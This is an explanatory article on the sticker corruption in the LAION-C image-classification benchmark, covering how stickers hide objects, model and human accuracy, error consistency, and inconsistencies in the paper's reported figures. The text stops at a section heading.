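# Sticker corruptions in image classification: why models follow pasted local content instead of the whole picture

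## Image classifiers, corruption tests, and local versus global evidence

In a sticker corruption, a program pastes many small squares, cut from other photographs, at random positions over a picture. Researchers use these images to test how well people and computer vision models recognise an object when much of it is covered. For example, a photograph of a fish in water might have a few hundred stickers pasted over it. One might show dog fur, another the edge of a wheel and another some leaves, with scraps of fish and water still visible in the gaps.

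In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested people and dozens of models on images of this kind. They reported that two large models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, when they made mistakes, typically named what the stickers showed and missed the picture underneath. Yet several models recognised these images more often than the best human observer. The main puzzle is therefore what evidence models use when they succeed or fail.

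### How a classifier processes an image

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to every category on a fixed list. The probabilities add up to 100%, and the category with the highest one counts as the answer. The usual list comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 mostly narrow categories. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that, given an ordinary photograph of a cat, assigned 71.1% to "tabby cat", 17.3% to "grey fox" and 3.3% to "Siamese cat". The list has no entry for "cannot tell", so a classifier shown the fish under its stickers still has to divide 100% among the categories it has.

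People can't choose quickly among 1,000 categories, so Li and colleagues merged 285 of them into 16 superclasses, including fish, dog, boat, chair and tool, and gave people and models the same 16 options. For the models, they averaged the probabilities of the categories in each superclass so that a superclass wouldn't score higher merely because it contained more categories.

Most image classifiers use one of two designs. The first, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Each filter is a grid of learned numbers. At every position, the network multiplies these numbers by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. This produces a map of where one pattern occurs in the image. The next layer applies filters to those maps, so each of its values depends on a larger area of the image. Early layers respond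 to edges and simple textures and deeper ones to parts of objects, as Vo (2026) explains in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on models that combine vision and language. To classify the image, the network then typically averages each map over all positions and computes the class scores from the averages. Averaging discards position, so the arrangement of parts can influence the answer only if an earlier layer has already turned it into a feature.

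The original vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), instead starts by cutting the image into a regular grid of squares, often 16 by 16 pixels. It treats each square as a token, much as a language model treats a word. With squares of that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The network converts each token's pixels into a vector (a list of numbers), adds a second vector that marks the token's position, and puts one extra token in front, from which it later reads the class.

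The tokens then pass through layers of attention. For token *i*, an attention layer compares that token with every token *j*, converts the comparisons into weights *a(i,j)* that sum to one, and computes a new vector:

new vector of token *i* = Σ over *j* of *a(i,j)* × *W* × (vector of token *j*)

Here *W* is a table of learned numbers. A token on the fish's tail can use information from a token on its head in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers before any of its values depends on both. The drawback is that a vision transformer has to learn nearly everything about how squares relate in space from data. When trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, Dosovitskiy and colleagues' transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 to 300 million images, they matched or outperformed those networks. Attention lets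 a network compare distant parts of an image, but the design doesn't force a trained network to rely on those comparisons.

### Training, and models that answer in text

In supervised training, humans label the images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability the network gives to the correct label. The algorithm does this by minimising −log *p*, where *p* is that probability.

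Image-text training replaces the labels with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs collected from the web to produce similar vectors for true pairs and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. Such a model can classify images without a fixed list of categories. The user writes some category names, and the model picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's vector.

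Masked image modelling needs no text or labels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) hid about 75% of the square patches in each training image and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest.

Developers often use several of these methods in sequence. In the LAION-C study, some networks began with image-text training on web data and others with masked image modelling, then both had supervised training on ImageNet. This makes it hard to attribute a good score from one of these networks to any single objective.

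A vision-language model differs from a classifier mainly in that it outputs text. It joins an image network to a language model through connecting layers, so each word it produces depends on both the picture and the preceding words. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, are vision-language models. To compare them with classifiers, Li and colleagues had to list the 16 categories in the instructions and tell the model to reply with exactly one, guessing if unsure. A vision-language model can also give reasons for its choice. These are useful clues, but they are further output of the same system and may not match the computation that produced the label.

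### Local evidence and global structure

Local evidence is a feature in one small region, such as scales, fur or an eye, that suggests the image's class by itself. Global structure is the arrangement of parts across the whole image. In an ordinary cat photograph the two agree, since the fur, the outline and the placement of the ears, legs and tail all suggest a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues tested images whose shape and texture conflicted. They used software that repaints one picture in the surface style of another to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the result as "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, while people still saw a cat. The researchers repeated this with 1,280 combinations of shape and texture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of the network's.

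It would be easy to conclude that local evidence means texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that. They point out that the repainting spread the second texture over the surroundings as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape, and that people answered by clicking on icons drawn as silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Their own experiment removed one kind of information at a time and recorded how much of the original accuracy survived:

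| What the researchers did to the image | ResNet-50, basic training | People |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces | 28% | 76% |
| Cut it into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces | 83% | – |
| Smoothed away the texture | 80% | – |

The network needed local shape, meaning contours and small parts that are lost when the image is cut into smaller pieces. It could do without most of the texture, and without the overall layout if the pieces stayed fairly large. A more modern training recipe raised the 28% to 62% with the same type of network, so the dependence comes at least partly from training. Burgert and colleagues correct the earlier account of which local cues matter, but they do not overturn the idea that older convolutional networks rely on small regions. That broader idea is the right one for stickers, because a piece of a real photograph can contain colour,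 texture and fragments of contour at once.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (the 2025 anagram study) scored 86 trained networks on pairs of images that show different objects built from the same patches. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor a preference for shape over texture fully explained the scores, so the ability to use global structure is separate from both. A network that calls the elephant-skinned cat a cat may still be poor at using the arrangement of parts.

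### From ImageNet-C to LAION-C

A corruption benchmark is a set of damaged test images with known labels. The long-standing reference is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of damage, from the families of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. To put easy and hard corruptions on one scale, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

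corruption error = (sum of the network's errors, levels 1–5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's errors, levels 1–5)

ResNet-50's average score across the 15 corruptions was 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet (lower is better). Most of this improvement came from better recognition of clean images, and corruption still caused almost as many extra errors.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to test how a network handles damage it has not met. Input unlike anything in the training data is called out-of-distribution. Blur and noise were out-of-distribution for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but not for later networks trained on hundreds of millions of unfiltered web images, many of them blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images,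 for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity with the corruptions as much as an ability to generalise.

It is less clear how much of this is due to familiarity. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined the related case of test sets made up of sketches and other renditions of ImageNet objects. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. But when they removed the LAION images that were closer to the test pictures than anything in ImageNet and retrained CLIP, its accuracy fell only slightly, so close matches were not the main reason for its success.

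Common corruptions remain a practical problem, even though they no longer make a clean test of unfamiliar input. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), Saxena, Suglia and Minervini tested open vision-language models on 49 kinds of image alteration. On one set of questions about images, mild glass blur, which is among the original 15 corruptions, lowered accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on average, while a severe change in brightness lowered it by 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that six industry models were generally unstable under everyday edits such as compression and contrast changes.

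LAION-C aims to restore that test with distortions too artificial to be common on the web. The six distortions are Mosaic (tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour), Glitched (shifted strips and colour channels), Vertical Lines (the image redrawn in short strokes), Geometric Shapes (overlapping figures on top), Stickers, and Luminance Checkerboard (a grid of brightened and darkened cells). As in ImageNet-C, each distortion has five intensity levels, and the correct label is still that of the original photograph.

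Part of the evidence that these images are unfamiliar comes from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is larger when two collections of images are less similar. It compares the average and spread of the feature vectors that a trained network produces for each collection. Using a CLIP-trained network, Li and colleagues obtained an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The LAION-C figure covers all six distortions together, so it does not show how unusual the sticker images are on their own.

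As corruption intensity rises, average accuracy on ImageNet-C stays nearly flat, close to 60% or above, while on LAION-C it drops steeply and the models' scores spread apart. The drop is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity than it may seem, because corruption can also make an image hard by destroying information, and stickers hide much of the object. It is also steep partly because the researchers tuned the strongest level until either people or a mid-sized vision transformer did no better than chance. Still, LAION-C separates current models in a way that ImageNet-C no longer does.

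### Two meanings of "background"

Li and colleagues use the word "background" in two senses. When they write that GPT-4o ignores the background in its sticker errors, they mean the whole original photograph beneath the stickers, including both the fish and the water. A clearer name for this is the underlying image. When they suggest that some vision transformers beat people by exploiting the background, they mean only the part of the photograph that surrounds the object, which here is the water. This is the scene background. A model that answers "fish" from a few visible scraps of water has used the underlying image, but it may not have used any part of the fish.

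## How the sticker images are made and how much stays visible

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from ImageNet's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs reserved for testing. They drew 500 photographs at random for each of the 16 superclasses, then removed by hand any that fitted two superclasses, such as a dog with a ball, or that a viewer would need special cultural knowledge to label. This left 273 photographs per superclass, or 4,368 in all, enough for a 3% difference between two models to be statistically significant. They then resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and kept the central 224 by 224.

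Applying six distortions at five levels to these 4,368 photographs produces 131,040 test images, of which 21,840 have stickers. Every level uses the same photographs, so a drop in a model's accuracy from one level to the next can't come from a harder set of photographs.

### The sticker recipe

For each sticker, the program takes a patch of 16 by 16 pixels from the ImageNet validation set and pastes it at a position chosen uniformly at random. It does this 100 times at level 1, 200 times at level 2, 400 at level 3, 600 at level 4 and 1,200 at level 5. Where stickers overlap, later ones cover earlier ones. Each sticker is a fourteenth of the image's width. In the laboratory, where people viewed the images from 65 centimetres, a sticker was about 4 millimetres wide on the screen.

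Li and colleagues do not mention matching the stickers to the picture they cover. If the program draws evenly from the whole validation set, most stickers come from photographs of things that are not on the list of answers. The 16 superclasses cover 285 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories according to the main text, or 200 according to the data sheet at the end of the paper. So between 20 and 28 of the 100 stickers at level 1 should come from a photograph of a possible answer, and on average one or two of those from the correct superclass. The stickers in an image therefore give weak evidence for many different categories, and few of them favor any one wrong answer.

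Each file name gives the superclass, the distortion and the level, and a user can trace the image back to its original photograph. The researchers describe no similar record of which stickers each image contains. To check whether a model's wrong answer matches a sticker, a user has to inspect the image, or make new images and record the stickers used in each.

### Crop or shrunken photograph

The recipe leaves out how a photograph becomes a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The program could crop a small square from the photograph or shrink the whole photograph to that size. Li and colleagues call the stickers "image patches", which suggests a crop, but elsewhere they use "sub-images" and "sticker-images", which could mean either.

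*Back to Source* (2026), a paper on classifiers that adjust themselves to new kinds of input while in use, describes later running the LAION-C code on other collections of photographs. The Mosaic and Stickers distortions both needed a "tile pool" of ImageNet validation images, which the team cut from 50,000 to 5,000 to save memory. The pool holds whole photographs, but a program can either crop or shrink them, so this doesn't show whether each sticker is part of a photograph or a smaller copy of it.

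GPT-4o labelled one Mosaic picture of fruit "butterfly", explaining that the picture contained "multiple small images, many of which depict butterflies". This is weak evidence that stickers are shrunken photographs, because it relies on the model's own account of its answer and the program may prepare stickers differently from Mosaic tiles.

What a sticker error means depends on whether the stickers are crops or shrunken photographs. A crop of 16 by 16 pixels contains about 0.5% of the area of a 224 by 224 photograph. If the photograph shows a dog, the crop will usually contain fur, grass or a short piece of outline, so a model that predicts "dog" from such crops is relying on texture and fragments. A shrunken photograph would contain the entire dog, with head, body and legs in the right places, but in only 256 pixels. A model that predicts "dog" from it may have recognised a complete object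 from the arrangement of its parts, and its mistake would be to classify one of the small pictures instead of the large one. The prediction would match the stickers in both cases, but only the crop version would show that the model had confused a small piece of surface with an object.

### How the researchers set the five levels

Li and colleagues chose levels that take accuracy from nearly perfect to pure guessing, as is standard in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. With 16 possible answers, guessing is right 6.25% of the time. They tuned the top level to that rate and chose the levels in between so that accuracy would fall gradually. The sticker levels covered the intended range, with their reference model, a larger vision transformer, scoring 97.3% at level 1 and 8.1% at level 5.

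This range is useful for comparing observers, because a test that everyone passes or everyone fails cannot show differences between them. The level numbers are only ranks, since neither the level nor the number of stickers is proportional to how much of the picture is covered. The number of stickers doubles at each step except from level 3 to level 4, where it grows by half.

### How much the stickers cover

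The researchers give no figure for the share of the whole image that stickers hide, but it follows from the recipe. A sticker has 16 × 16 = 256 pixels and the image has 224 × 224 = 50,176, so one sticker covers 1/196 of the image. If edge effects are ignored, it misses any given pixel with probability 1 − 1/196. For the pixel to stay visible, all *N* stickers have to miss it, so on average the covered share is:

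covered share = 1 − (1 − 256/50,176)^*N*

It would take 196 stickers to cover the whole image if none overlapped, but they land at random, so 200 stickers cover only about 64% of it. The table compares this calculated coverage with the share of the object that Li and colleagues report as covered. The last column gives the calculated average number of stickers that no later sticker overlaps.

| Level | Stickers pasted | Share of image covered (calculated) | Share of object covered (reported) | Stickers still whole (calculated) |
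|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40.0% | 65.8% | 45 |
| 2 | 200 | 64.0% | 76.5% | 51 |
| 3 | 400 | 87.1% | 86.2% | 52 |
| 4 | 600 | 95.4% | 89.5% | 52 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 99.8% | 91.6% | 52 |

The number of whole stickers barely changes after level 2, since each new sticker is likely to cover part of an old one. But the visible share of the underlying image falls from 36% at level 2 to 0.2% at level 5, or about 108 scattered pixels, as sticker fragments fill the space. Higher levels therefore make the task harder mainly by hiding the original image, and only to a small extent by adding intact misleading content. Even at level 1, where 60% of the pixels are visible, a much smaller share of the squares that a vision transformer uses as tokens is completely free of stickers.

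Reported coverage is 26 percentage points higher than calculated coverage at level 1, about equal at level 3, and 8 points lower at level 5. One column describes the whole image and the other only the object, but that alone should not cause these gaps, because if stickers land evenly, they hide the same average share of any region.

Placement could explain part of the gap. If the program keeps every sticker entirely inside the frame, fewer reach the border and more land in the middle, where photographers tend to put the object. The covered share of the central area then rises to 44% at level 1, which is closer to the reported 65.8% but well short of it. At level 4 it rises to 97%, further from the reported 89.5%.

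No single sticker size would solve the problem either. Stickers would have to be about 23 pixels wide for 100 of them to cover 65.8% of the image, but about 10 pixels wide for 1,200 of them to cover only 91.6%. Changing the canvas size fails for the same reason, unless the size varies from level to level.

The researchers may also have measured something other than pasted pixels, since they do not describe their method. If they compared the images before and after and allowed some tolerance, sticker pixels that resembled the original would have counted as uncovered, which would lower the figures at the top levels. If they used software to outline the object and recorded how much of it the software could still find, a few stickers might have made it miss a large part of the object, and at level 5 it might have mistaken some stickers for the object. The first error could raise the figures and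 the second could lower them. The published images may also follow slightly different settings from those in the paper, which has other small inconsistencies, such as two different counts of ImageNet categories.

The disagreement matters most at level 5. If a fish fills a quarter of the picture, the reported figure implies that about 1,050 of its pixels remain visible, enough for a few patches of scales or part of a fin. The calculation implies that only about 27 remain, spread over the whole body. A model could get the answer right from the fish itself with 1,050 pixels, but hardly with 27.

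### Mosaic keeps the layout that stickers destroy

Li and colleagues grouped Stickers with Mosaic because they believe a model can solve either one only if it integrates the whole image and isn't misled by the small pictures inside it. Both distortions contain many pieces of other photographs, each of which can suggest its own class, but they differ in what remains of the original image.

To make a Mosaic image, the program divides the photograph into square tiles, computes the average colour of each one, and replaces it with the picture from the ImageNet validation set whose average colour is closest. In a photograph of an orange fish in blue water, bluish pictures replace the water and orange ones replace the fish. None of the original pixels remain, but the image still has an orange fish shape on a blue background.

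The settings for the five levels are 4, 6, 8, 16 and 28. The paper's text describes these numbers as the number of tiles along each side of the image, but the table caption calls them tile sizes. If they were tile counts, level 1 would have just 16 large tiles and would be the hardest. But the reference model scored 89.0% at level 1 and 14.7% at level 5, so the numbers are more likely tile widths in pixels. Level 1 would then have 3,136 tiles, each little more than a dot of colour, and level 5 would have 64 tiles large enough to show recognisable pictures. The misleading content would therefore become clearer as the level rises.

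Stickers affect colour quite differently, because the program chooses them without regard to what lies beneath. Over any sizeable region, the average colour of a sticker image is roughly:

average colour = *v* × (original colour) + (1 − *v*) × (average colour of all stickers)

where *v* is the share of original pixels still visible. The second term is about the same everywhere in the image, so the difference in colour between the fish and the water shrinks to *v* times its original size. By the calculation above, that is 60% at level 1, 36% at level 2, 5% at level 4 and almost nothing at level 5. The random colours of individual stickers add noise that makes the remaining difference harder to see. In a Mosaic image, the difference stays close to full strength at every level.

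This also means that Mosaic requires holistic integration more strictly. The only evidence about the object in a Mosaic image is its colours and the arrangement of its tiles. A lightly stickered image can have a gap that shows an eye or a fin, which might be enough for a correct answer. The model would still have to work out that the eye belongs to the underlying image and not to a sticker, which may require comparing the gap with others nearby. The construction of sticker images makes a global strategy useful, but a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used one.

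The two distortions are easiest to compare at level 4, where the Mosaic tiles are the same size as the stickers if the Mosaic settings are widths. The reference model's accuracy began at about 15% on both. After Li and colleagues trained it on distorted images, it reached 69.6% on Mosaic, where no original pixels remain, but only 31.8% on Stickers, where about 5% should remain. With suitable training, the model could classify images better from a colour layout made entirely of other pictures than from scattered pieces of the original.

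## How accurately models and people classify sticker images

### The human experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 20 university students with normal or corrected vision and no colour blindness, then excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The other 19 each classified 600 distorted images in a dark cabin, giving 11,400 trials across all six distortions. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, followed by 16 icons, one for each superclass. The student had 2 seconds to click one, and a message prompted them to choose when 0.75 seconds remained.

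The students first practised on 45 clean images and 45 distorted ones. The practice distortions differed from those in the test, so nobody had practised on stickers. The main experiment had ten blocks of 60 images, five with one distortion and five with another. Each student therefore saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each, spread evenly over the five levels.

This makes the human sticker scores less precise than the total of 11,400 trials suggests. If the researchers divided the distortions evenly, only six or seven students saw stickers, in about 1,900 trials. The "best human observer" on stickers would then be the best of those six or seven, and a score based on 300 images has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Using the top score also slightly overstates human accuracy, because the highest score in a small group usually reflects luck as well as skill.

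The time limits worked against the students, who might have recognised more with longer viewing and presumably lost any trial in which they didn't click in time. But they could get used to the stickers over 300 images, while a classifier with fixed weights can't learn from the images it has already seen.

The students earned 12 euros an hour, plus 50 cents for each block in which they got more than 90% right. If that threshold applied to every block, nobody could realistically have earned the bonus in the sticker blocks, because a fifth of the images had 1,200 stickers each. The bonus probably did little to motivate the students in those blocks.

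### Sticker scores

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. Guessing would give 6.25%. EVA-G, BEiT-v2-L and EVA02-L are vision transformers pretrained with masked image modelling. ViT-H, also a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-XXL, a large modern convolutional network, were pretrained on paired images and text, as in CLIP.

| Observer | Stickers | All six distortions |
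|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| BEiT-v2-L | 43.8 | 47.7 |
| EVA02-L | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Best human | 35.7 | 55.2 |
| Average human | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| ViT-H | 24.6 | 57.3 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 20.8 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 19.9 |

EVA-G classified sticker images more accurately than any of the students, scoring almost 18 points above the best one. The small human sample can't explain a gap that large. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Li and colleagues describe as misled by stickers, scored 0.8 and 2.4 points above the best student. Those leads are within the uncertainty of the human score, so it is safer to say that the two models matched the best student and beat the average one.

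The average student classified sticker images more accurately than 12 of the 18 models for which Li and colleagues list sticker scores, including two large modern networks, ViT-H and ConvNeXt-XXL. A model's accuracy on clean photographs does not predict its accuracy on sticker images. ViT-H and ConvNeXt-XXL both score 88.6% on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and EVA-G scores 89.8%, but on stickers EVA-G scores about 30 points higher than either.

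The averages also limit what the scores at individual levels could be. ResNet-50's average of 7.0% is barely above guessing. If it did only as well as guessing at levels 2 to 5, it got only about 10% right at level 1, where some 60% of the original pixels are still visible. EVA-G averaged 53.4%, so even if it made no mistakes at levels 1 and 2, it must have averaged at least 22% over the three hardest levels, more than three times the rate of guessing.

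The students did better, relative to the models, on some of the other distortions. On Mosaic, which preserves the layout of the photograph but not its pixels, the best student scored 58.0% and the best model 53.6%. On Glitched they were almost level, at 78.7% and 78.2%. But on Geometric Shapes, which hides parts of the object as stickers do, the best student again fell behind, scoring 40.4% against EVA-G's 81.0%. The 55.2% given for the best human across all six distortions is the average of the best scores on each. No single student can have achieved it, because each saw only two distortions.

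The observers also classified different numbers of images. The classifiers labeled all 21,840 sticker images in the benchmark, whereas GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each labeled 8,000, made from 100 photographs per superclass. Since all the groups saw every level and every superclass, this difference affects the precision of the scores more than their fairness.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier. There appear to be no published sticker scores for models released in 2025 or 2026.

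### How much can a model learn to recognise under the stickers?

Low scores could mean that the stickers destroy the information needed for a correct answer. To check this, Li and colleagues further trained ViT-H, their reference model, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions, then tested it again on LAION-C. The table shows its accuracy on stickers in percent.

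| Level | Stickers pasted | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 77.8 | 96.5 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 400 | 28.7 | 63.7 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 600 | 14.9 | 31.8 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 8.1 | 14.3 | 6.2 |

The largest gain came at level 3, where the model classified almost 64% of images correctly after training, more than twice its earlier score. Those images contained enough evidence to classify them, so many of the model's original mistakes at that level did not come from missing information. At levels 4 and 5, the model still got most images wrong after training on hundreds of thousands of examples, so missing information is a more likely explanation for those mistakes.

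Even at level 5, where by the earlier calculation only about 108 original pixels remain, the model scored above the 6.25% expected from guessing. It scored 8.1% before training and 14.3% after. If the researchers used all 4,368 photographs at that level, luck alone would rarely move a guesser's score by more than 0.7 points, so both results are far outside the range of chance.

The trained scores are a reasonable practical target, but the experiment doesn't show that they are a limit. Li and colleagues describe them as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach, but another model might extract more information from the same images. They also note that more careful training might raise the scores. EVA-G, which had no training on stickers, already averaged 53.4%, compared with 61.0% for the five trained scores above.

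The trained scores also don't show what a person could achieve. Li and colleagues think the model probably learned features that people don't use, such as patterns that happen to occur with a class in photographs. They ran the test only to measure the remaining signal, and they advise against training on LAION-C to improve a model's robustness.

Training on the distortions only slightly reduced accuracy on clean photographs, from 99.8% to 99.2% with the 16 superclasses as options. Stickers remained the hardest distortion. At level 5, the trained model scored 47.7% on Mosaic, the sticker distortion, and between 73.7% and 93.4% on the other four.

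### Conflicting figures for ViT-H

ViT-H's scores before training average 45.4% over the five levels, but Li and colleagues list its sticker accuracy as 24.6% in both of their summary tables. If the level 1 score of 97.3% is correct, the other four levels would have to average only 6.4% to produce that figure. It is hard to believe that the model went from nearly perfect to guessing when the number of stickers rose from 100 to 200.

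The discrepancy is even larger for Geometric Shapes, where the scores before training average 12.3% but the summary tables give 64.4%. For the other four distortions, the two sets of figures differ by no more than 0.2 points. The sticker scores after training also differ, but by less, averaging 61.0% in the breakdown by level and 67.4% in the summary. The conference's page for the paper by Li and colleagues shows no correction.

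The difference changes how ViT-H compares with people. At 24.6%, it is worse than the average student, but at 45.4% it beats the best student by almost 10 points and ranks second in the table of sticker scores. The benefit from training is equally uncertain. It is about 16 points if both averages come from the breakdown and 43 if both come from the summary. Both versions support the conclusion that the untrained model failed to use available evidence, but the exact gain at any one level is less reliable.

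The breakdown's odd figures for ViT-H, 12.3% on Geometric Shapes and 45.4% on Stickers, are close to the summary's figures for BEiT-v2-L, 11.8% and 43.8%. The researchers may have copied two sets of results from the wrong model. Or they may have changed these two distortions during the project and published some scores from an earlier version.

BEiT-v2-L scored far above ResNet-50 on five distortions but well below it on Geometric Shapes, with 11.8% against 21.2%. A smaller version of BEiT-v2 shows the same dip. This could be a real weakness, or both models may have been tested on different images from the rest, which would cast doubt on BEiT-v2-L's place in the table too. EVA-G shows no such anomaly, so it provides the best evidence that a model can beat people on stickers.

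### Do people and models fail on the same images?

Two observers with the same accuracy may succeed on quite different images. Error consistency, written κ, measures how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same image, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers have accuracies *p* and *q*, and their successes are independent, they will both be right on a share *pq* of the images and both be wrong on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The expected agreement is the sum of these two shares.

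Suppose a student recognises 40 out of 100 sticker images and a model recognises 50. By chance, they would both be right on 20 images and both be wrong on 30, so the expected agreement is 50%. If they are actually both right on 30 and both wrong on 40, the observed agreement is 70%, and κ = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If they agreed on only 50 images at the same accuracies, κ would be 0. A negative κ means that they agree less often than expected by chance.

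Error consistency doesn't depend on which wrong answer an observer gives. If a boat lies under the stickers, a model that answers "dog" and a student who answers "chair" count as agreeing, because both are wrong. The measure therefore can't show whether the same stickers mislead people and models.

Li and colleagues compared each model's answers with the students' answers on the same images. They report κ from 0 to 0.4 in the text but from 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption, and give no separate range for stickers. They conclude that models and people still make quite different mistakes, even where their accuracy is similar. Earlier models had shown about the same range on other images, so the researchers think the gain in accuracy had not made models more human-like.

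The first of three difficulties in interpreting these values is that two observers with different accuracies can't reach a κ of 1. In the example above, the highest possible value is 0.8, which requires the model to recognise all 40 images the student recognised plus ten more. For EVA-G and the average student, who score 67.5% and 47.0% over all six distortions, the maximum is about 0.6. Some of the apparent difference between a very accurate model and a person therefore comes from the gap in accuracy.

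Mixing levels has the opposite effect. Suppose a student and a model each get 90% of images right at level 1 and 10% at level 5, and their errors are unrelated within each level. Over both levels, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the images, compared with 50% expected by chance, so κ is 0.64. That value could be mistaken for evidence of many shared errors, when it comes only from both doing worse with more stickers. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all human responses, so their reported values may include this effect.

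The most important gap is the lack of a comparison between people. No two students saw the same image, so each image has only one human response, and it is impossible to calculate how consistent two students would have been. A κ of 0.4 between a model and a person would be low if two people typically reached 0.8, but unremarkable if they typically reached 0.45.

### Newer models on silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) includes that comparison between people, but with a different kind of image. Athreya and Malladi tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as aeroplanes, bears and bicycles, with 16 categories to choose from. They took the images and the answers of ten people from the same 2018 experiments as the cat with elephant skin. A silhouette has a complete outline and no covering or misleading content, so it tests recognition from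 shape.

Ten people had classified every silhouette, so the researchers could give partial credit for agreement. If seven of the ten recognised an image, a model received 0.7 for recognising it and 0.3 for missing it. The researchers averaged these values over the 80 images and applied the same correction for chance. They also calculated κ for each of the 45 pairs of people. The average was 0.489, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so people differ a lot from one another even on plain silhouettes. Compared with these values, the upper end of the LAION-C range doesn't look especially low, though the different images and the mixing of levels rule out a direct comparison.

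The people recognised 71.9% of the silhouettes on average, and 34 of the 45 models did better. With only 80 images, many of those leads are small compared with the uncertainty. For 13 of the 34, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the human average. Four of the 34 also matched or exceeded the average consistency between people:

| Observer | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
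|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1 | 0.493 |
| SigLIP | 83.8 | 0.365 |

SigLIP, the image-text model in the last row, is similar to CLIP. It recognised more silhouettes than three of the four models above it, but its errors were much less like those of people. Across all 45 models, the correlation between the accuracy and consistency rankings was only 0.38. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy were typically about 78% as consistent with people as people were with each other.

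Athreya and Malladi also counted how often each model gave the most common human answer, whether or not it was correct, which gives information about the wrong answers that κ leaves out. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer for 77.5% of the silhouettes and the most common human answer for 81.2%. This means that when the most common human answer was wrong, Claude gave that answer more often than the correct one. SigLIP did the reverse, giving the correct answer for 83.8% of the silhouettes and the most common human answer for 75.0%.

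Newer models did not always make more human-like errors. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were both slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their consistency with people was only 0.329 and 0.389. The Opus 4.6 result shows that a model can be more accurate than people and still have difficulty with the same images. It doesn't show that the model recognises shapes the way people do, because different processes can lead to similar errors.

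A model that does well on stickers may not do well on silhouettes. BEiT-v2-L is near the top of the sticker table, but BEiT, the predecessor of BEiT-v2, recognised only 36.2% of the silhouettes, the lowest score of all 45 models. The two tests are not directly comparable, because for the silhouettes Athreya and Malladi used a smaller network and matched its features to class averages from other silhouettes, while for the stickers Li and colleagues used a complete classifier trained on labelled photographs.

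## Misled by the stickers or deprived of the object

Stickers can make a model fail by hiding the object, which removes evidence for the right answer, or by showing parts of other things, which adds evidence for wrong ones. If a model answers "dog" when there is a fish under the stickers, it may have responded to a patch of dog fur, or it may have had too little of the fish to go on and guessed. Li and colleagues attribute the errors of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to the content of the stickers, but they published very little evidence that could separate the two explanations.

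### The claim about GPT-4o and Gemini

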